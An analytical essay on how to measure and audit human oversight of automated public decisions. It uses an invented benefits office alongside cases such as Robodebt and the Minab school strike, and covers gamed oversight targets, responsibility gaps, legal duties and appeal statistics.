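Once a minister sets a target, the office has a reason to change the number in the easiest way. If the target is for people to sign half of all decisions, the office could meet it in several ways without reviewing one more claim.

| What the office does | Signed by a person | Genuinely reviewed | What would reveal it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 14% | |
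| Has a supervisor release 2,000 automatic outcomes in batches | 60% | 14% | Many decisions with the same account and time |
| Splits each caseworker's claim into two decisions, eligibility and amount | 57% | 20% | More decisions than claimants with an outcome |
| Labels 2,000 automatic outcomes "lapsed" and leaves them out | 50% | 18% | Letters and payments with no matching decision |

Publishing the share of decisions that people actually reviewed alongside the share they signed exposes the added signatures, because only the signed share rises. It doesn't expose the other two methods, which raise both shares by changing the denominator. An outside auditor therefore has to define in advance what counts as one decision, and count outcomes from letters and payments rather than from the office's own list of decisions.

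Staff hours are another useful check. If caseworkers go from signing 4,000 claims to signing 6,000 without any extra hours, they have a third less time for each. An office that had really increased human review would normally have needed more staff, or should be able to explain how it managed without them.

A target for overrides would be worse, because the office could meet it by harming claimants. If it installed software that made 200 more mistakes a month, and caseworkers caught 45% of them, overrides would rise from 120 to 210. The share changed by a person would rise from 1.2% to 2.1%, and 110 more claims would be decided wrongly. The index in *Memetic Capture* would have a milder version of this problem, because it counts human oversight as meaningful only if documented override rates exceed a minimum. An editor could meet that minimum by swapping two neighbouring items on a page every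 hour.

Institutions can also choose which results to publish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* predicts that companies whose oversight systems do well in tests might share those results selectively. To prevent this, an institution can commit to a publication date and a fixed set of figures before the audit begins, and let the auditor publish the figures if the institution doesn't.

If ministers want a target anyway, the least bad choice is probably the share of refusals and stopped payments that people genuinely review. Outside raters would judge this from a random sample of closed cases. The office could still game the target by approving doubtful claims automatically, which would leave fewer refusals to review, so the auditor should also check a sample of automatic approvals.

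## What the figure says about accountability and oversight

A high share of human decisions does not show that somebody will answer for the wrong ones, or that few are wrong. Suppose an auditor confirms that caseworkers at the invented benefits office genuinely reviewed every refusal it issued last month. A careful caseworker could still have applied an unlawful rule that somebody else wrote, or missed the software's mistakes because nobody told her what kind it makes. Automated decisions can also be subject to accountability and oversight. A council has to answer for a parking fine that it issued automatically, and a second program can catch errors that people miss.

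### Outcomes that nobody controlled

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that we can fairly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. By this standard, the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible while it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

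A machine that learns while in use fits neither case. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, and nobody in the building gave a command that caused it. Matthias calls this problem the responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over what the machine did to take responsibility for it.

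Software that applies a fixed income limit leaves no responsibility gap, since somebody chose the limit. A model that retrains itself every month on the office's past decisions is closer to Matthias's adaptive lift. A manager may be unable to predict which claims the model will refuse, but she can still know that some refusals will surprise her, and she chose to use it. Matthias accepts that manufacturers might similarly be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without disclosing its dangers. He considers it unrealistic for society to give up learning machines, but a single benefits office usually can. The gap therefore seems real when assigning blame for a particular refusal, but much smaller when assigning blame for the decision to use the model.

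Adding signatures doesn't give people more control over decisions. A caseworker who signs a refusal she could neither predict nor check has no more control over it than her manager does.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

A signature can also put blame on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the people who operate automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology.

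Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument directly showed them the water level in the steam generator tank, and nothing in the control room indicated that a routine test two days earlier had left some valves closed. Managers had known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that news coverage, which relied on press releases from the plant's management and the authorities, concentrated on them and paid little attention to those who designed the control room or skimped on maintenance.

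Elish also mentions a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez, the only person the criminal courts punished, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

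Batch approval could create a moral crumple zone in the invented office, because the supervisor who released the automatic outcomes would be the obvious person to discipline when a refusal was wrong. Caseworkers who sign decisions without properly reviewing them also risk being blamed. Some of them are careless, but if the office gives them four minutes for a 15-minute job, much of the blame belongs to whoever set the workload.

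### Institutions answer for their software

One reply to both arguments is that they concern which individual to blame, while the institution must answer for a decision whether a person or an AI made it. Courts and regulators mostly take this view. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Britain's data protection regulator applies the same principle to AI agents. One of its officials, Richard Nevinson, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

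Public bodies may also lack the legal power to let software decide. In *AI and Public Law*, the Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) points out that when Parliament gives a decision to a particular person, that person generally can't pass it to someone else. English law lets ministers act through officials in their departments, but Sales warns against assuming that this extends to automated systems. It is also not enough for the right person to sign the decision. Sales cites a case in which a Home Secretary acted as a rubber stamp for other people's advice. An institution's human share can therefore affect whether its decisions are valid, as well as who answers for them.

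But an answerable institution does little for people who can't get a remedy from it. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights warns in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI has affected them, and that gaps between regulators will leave some of them without redress. The committee also objects that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot the risks. If the invented office bought faulty software on such terms, it would have to compensate its claimants, while the supplier might pay nothing even though it could have prevented the fault.

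### The duty to inquire into the software

English law may also require officials to find out whether the software works before they rely on it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, bases this argument on *Tameside*, a 1976 case about schools. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. He had not established whether the council could manage without the teachers, so he had not informed himself adequately.

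Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation has the same duty, and that it covers the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The more the decision depends on the system, the more the authority should find out about it.

This test would usually not be demanding. Courts mostly let the authority decide what to investigate, and they intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it can be strict enough, because information about a system's reliability may become so central that a decision made without it is irrational. Courts may not accept Huq's argument, but Sales similarly suggests that judges should examine whether the official considered how accurate the system is in live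 use and which relevant factors it leaves out.

If Huq is right, the audits described earlier have a legal use. A caseworker at the invented office can't test the software herself, but the office can tell her what share of planted errors caseworkers caught and roughly how many real ones they missed. An authority that relied heavily on software and had never tried to obtain such figures would struggle to show that it had made reasonable inquiries. Claimants would still have to obtain the evidence, and judicial review seldom involves live witnesses or compulsory disclosure of documents. Sales expects courts to need more technical evidence when software is involved.

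### Who was responsible for Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how little the human share of decisions may matter to accountability. Its central flaw was that the software often took the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office and divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Averaging would credit her with A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The government then expected people in her position to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

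Benefit entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so average earnings could not prove that they owed anything. A debt calculated this way would have been just as unlawful if an official had worked it out by hand and considered it carefully. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It traced who had proposed the scheme, what legal advice they had received and who had defended it after criticism, and spent little effort on dividing the notices between people and software. Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began, had seen advice that it would need a change in the law, but the proposal he took to Cabinet no longer mentioned this. The Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask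 why the warning had disappeared, a finding he rejected. It also criticised senior civil servants. The criticism of Morrison closely resembles the duty in *Tameside*, since it concerns what a decision-maker failed to find out.

The Commission's evidence came from emails, drafts and legal advice, which would not appear in a log of who approved each debt notice. To find out who is accountable for a scheme, an auditor therefore has to examine how the institution adopted it, and those documents have to be kept as carefully as the case records.

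### The strike on the school in Minab

Accountability is harder to trace when the records are secret. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. President Trump publicly blamed Iran before the American investigation had finished.

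The American military relied for targeting on Palantir's Maven system, which analyses satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (a July 2026 commentary) reports 13,500 US strikes in Iran and says Maven supported almost all of them. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

People involved have since given different accounts of what the software did. Officials who took part in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what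 role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

All three accounts could be true. Software that works as its makers intended can present a target based on old data, and an officer who trusts it too much can approve the strike. A count of human decisions would then record the strike as a human decision without showing why it happened.

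It isn't publicly established whether Maven first proposed the site, ranked a target that analysts had already listed, or only displayed it. It is also unclear whether Claude processed anything about the school. To settle this, investigators would need the target's file with the date of each image, the log of what each system received and produced, and the name of everyone who approved the strike, with what they saw and how long they had. They would also need any warnings that staff raised beforehand. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

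According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, the US command for the region responded to the strike by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, although the military has not officially accepted responsibility. More checking by AI might have caught an out-of-date image. But Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's introduction made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Deaths could rise for other reasons, such as more strikes, so the military would have to publish error rates from before and after a change for anyone to know whether it helped.

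### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green thinks that governments have been too ready to treat human involvement as a safeguard. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep the discretion to override it, and others require that human involvement be meaningful.

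Green reviews experiments and finds that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. He argues that requiring oversight anyway does harm, because it makes a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate risk score by pointing out that an official has the last word. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official, who becomes what Elish would call a moral crumple zone.

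He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification, and the agency should need democratic approval to proceed.

In the invented office, that evidence could come from a trial on old claims with known answers. In the earlier example, the software alone was right on 90% of claims and caseworkers using it were right on 94%, which would support keeping the caseworkers as a safeguard. If caseworkers using the software had been right on only 89%, the office could not honestly describe their review as protection against the software's errors.

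Defenders of human oversight have several replies. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people have many roles besides correcting errors. A person may be there to treat claimants with dignity, to justify the decision, to slow the process down or to take over when the system fails. Someone who is bad at finding errors may still do these jobs well. But they want lawmakers to specify what the person is for, rather than leave the requirement vague, and to design the whole system around that purpose.

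In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight can be effective if the overseer has enough power over the system, understands the situation, can control her own actions and has suitable intentions. On this view, the failures Green describes may show that agencies gave people oversight jobs they could not do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent this through the way systems are designed. Green's proposal would still be useful, because a trial would show whether the design had worked.

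Evidence since 2022 mostly supports Green's doubts. Human review did not prevent discrimination in the European Commission's experiment, and most of Anthropic's testers failed to refuse a dangerous command. But Allegheny County's hotline staff noticed some of the risks that their tool had underestimated. Results vary with the task, so there is good reason to test each arrangement before relying on it. One test before launch isn't enough, because oversight that works in a trial may weaken after months of routine approvals.

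### Whether a higher human share improves decisions

Human overrides don't necessarily correct the software's mistakes, though people who want more human decisions often assume they do. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this assumption on American bail judges. Researchers can observe misconduct only by people who were released, so the three developed methods to estimate what detained people would have done. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have, and to overreact less to dramatic events.

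Encouraging overrides would therefore have made that court system less accurate, unless the encouragement was limited to the best judges. Managers could use similar comparisons to decide whose overrides to rely on, but with few cases per caseworker, they would often mistake luck for skill.

In the Dane County bail experiment, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the tool's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and that replacing the judge with the tool, or with a language model, would have produced worse decisions. Both studies can be right, because the judges and tools were different. AI has also improved a great deal since both sets of cases, so neither study shows how a current system would compare with a judge.

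In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If this pattern holds, some human reviews that now improve decisions will gradually start to make them worse as AI improves.

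The best arrangement may involve fewer human judgments in carefully chosen places. MASAI, a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, compared AI-supported breast cancer screening with the usual practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, which cut the number of readings by 44%. In results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial established that the AI group did no worse. A radiologist still read every scan, so a count of scans signed by a radiologist would show no change.

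Some overrides reduce accuracy but serve another aim. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia tended to be more lenient towards young defendants than the risk score suggested. Young people reoffend more often, so this leniency made sentences match risk less closely. But many people regard youth as a reason for mercy, and the score could not take that into account. Overrides can also make decisions fairer. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues found that staff in Allegheny County reduced the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced.

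### Reasons for human decisions besides accuracy

Even if software were always more accurate, there would be arguments for leaving some decisions to people. Sales emphasises dignity. A hearing gives an official useful information, but it also lets the person affected be heard by another human being. Predictive models often rely on the assumption that people will behave as they did before, which overlooks their ability to change. He also thinks people should remain as "safety-valves" in areas such as welfare and social housing, where a rule can produce an unjust result that nobody foresaw.

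These are good reasons to offer hearings, but weaker reasons to require a person to sign each decision. A claimant gains no dignity when a caseworker approves the refusal of her claim in four seconds without reading what she wrote. She might prefer an instant automatic decision and a proper conversation with someone if she disagrees. Sales also recognises that automation can serve the rule of law by treating like cases alike and recording how the state used its power.

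That record matters for contestability, meaning a person's ability to challenge a decision. To challenge a refusal, a claimant needs to know the reason for it, and a caseworker's vague note may help her less than a precise printout from the software. British data protection law gives people the rights to contest a decision and obtain human intervention only if the decision was solely automated. If the invented office raised the share of decisions its staff genuinely reviewed from 14% to 40%, about 2,600 more claimants a month would lose those rights, although they could still use the ordinary routes of appeal.

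Separately, a decision's legitimacy may depend on who made it. People may accept a tax partly because they can vote out the politicians who imposed it, and a prison sentence partly because the judge has heard them. Sales cites research that links acceptance of official decisions to the perceived fairness of the procedure. This seems to justify having people decide mainly where the choice involves contested values. Few people would consider a tax bill less legitimate because a computer had added up their payslips.

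Finally, an institution that stops making a kind of decision may lose the people who know how, and with them the ability to take those decisions back. A study of 19 doctors in Poland, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, found that their detection rate for precancerous growths during colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% before their clinics introduced an AI system to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. It still suggests that an office should have caseworkers decide some claims unaided, even if they are slightly less accurate, to keep the skills it would need if it had to switch the software off. Moon and Boudreaux's proposed minimum of human participation could serve the same purpose.

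### What to publish beside the share

An auditor should report how often people appeal and how often they win, separately for each way of deciding. The figures below are for the invented office's refusals in one month.

| Who or what refused the claim | Refusals | Appeals | Reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Software alone | 200 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Caseworkers | 960 | 106 | 50 | 47% |
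| Total | 1,160 | 116 | 58 | 50% |

Software's refusals were more likely than caseworkers' to be overturned on appeal, but only 5% of the people it refused appealed, compared with 11% of those whom caseworkers refused. The totals leave the true error rate very uncertain. It is 5% of all refusals if every unappealed refusal was correct, and 50% if unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones. The auditor can narrow this range with blind second decisions on a random sample of the unappealed refusals.

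Someone also has to act on the reversals. From 2017, an Australian tribunal repeatedly found that Robodebt's averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings but kept using the method on other people. The auditor should therefore list the reasons for successful appeals and record whether the office changed the rule or only the claimant's payment.

The report should name an owner for each system and each rule, with the authority and budget to change it. A junior manager without either would be a new moral crumple zone. Each year, the owner could sign a statement that she has seen the latest error rates, the results of any planted errors and the legal advice the system depends on. If something went wrong, investigators would know what she had been told and whether she had asked about it.

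Finally, the auditor should establish who can stop the system and how long it takes. The invented office's software closes about 200 claims a day. If the office takes 12 days to suspend it after staff first report a serious fault, the software will close about 2,400 more claims in that time. The office should publish the date of its last practice shutdown and how many claims its caseworkers could handle without the software.

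A power to stop is also more likely to work if it doesn't depend on a manager's courage. The commentary on America's AI war criticizes the lack of a rule requiring the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly after it causes grave civilian harm. A benefits office could write such a rule in advance. For example, the rule could require software to stop refusing claims by itself if more than 5% of its refusals in any month turn out to be wrong. Automatic approvals could continue during the pause, so eligible claimants would still receive their money.
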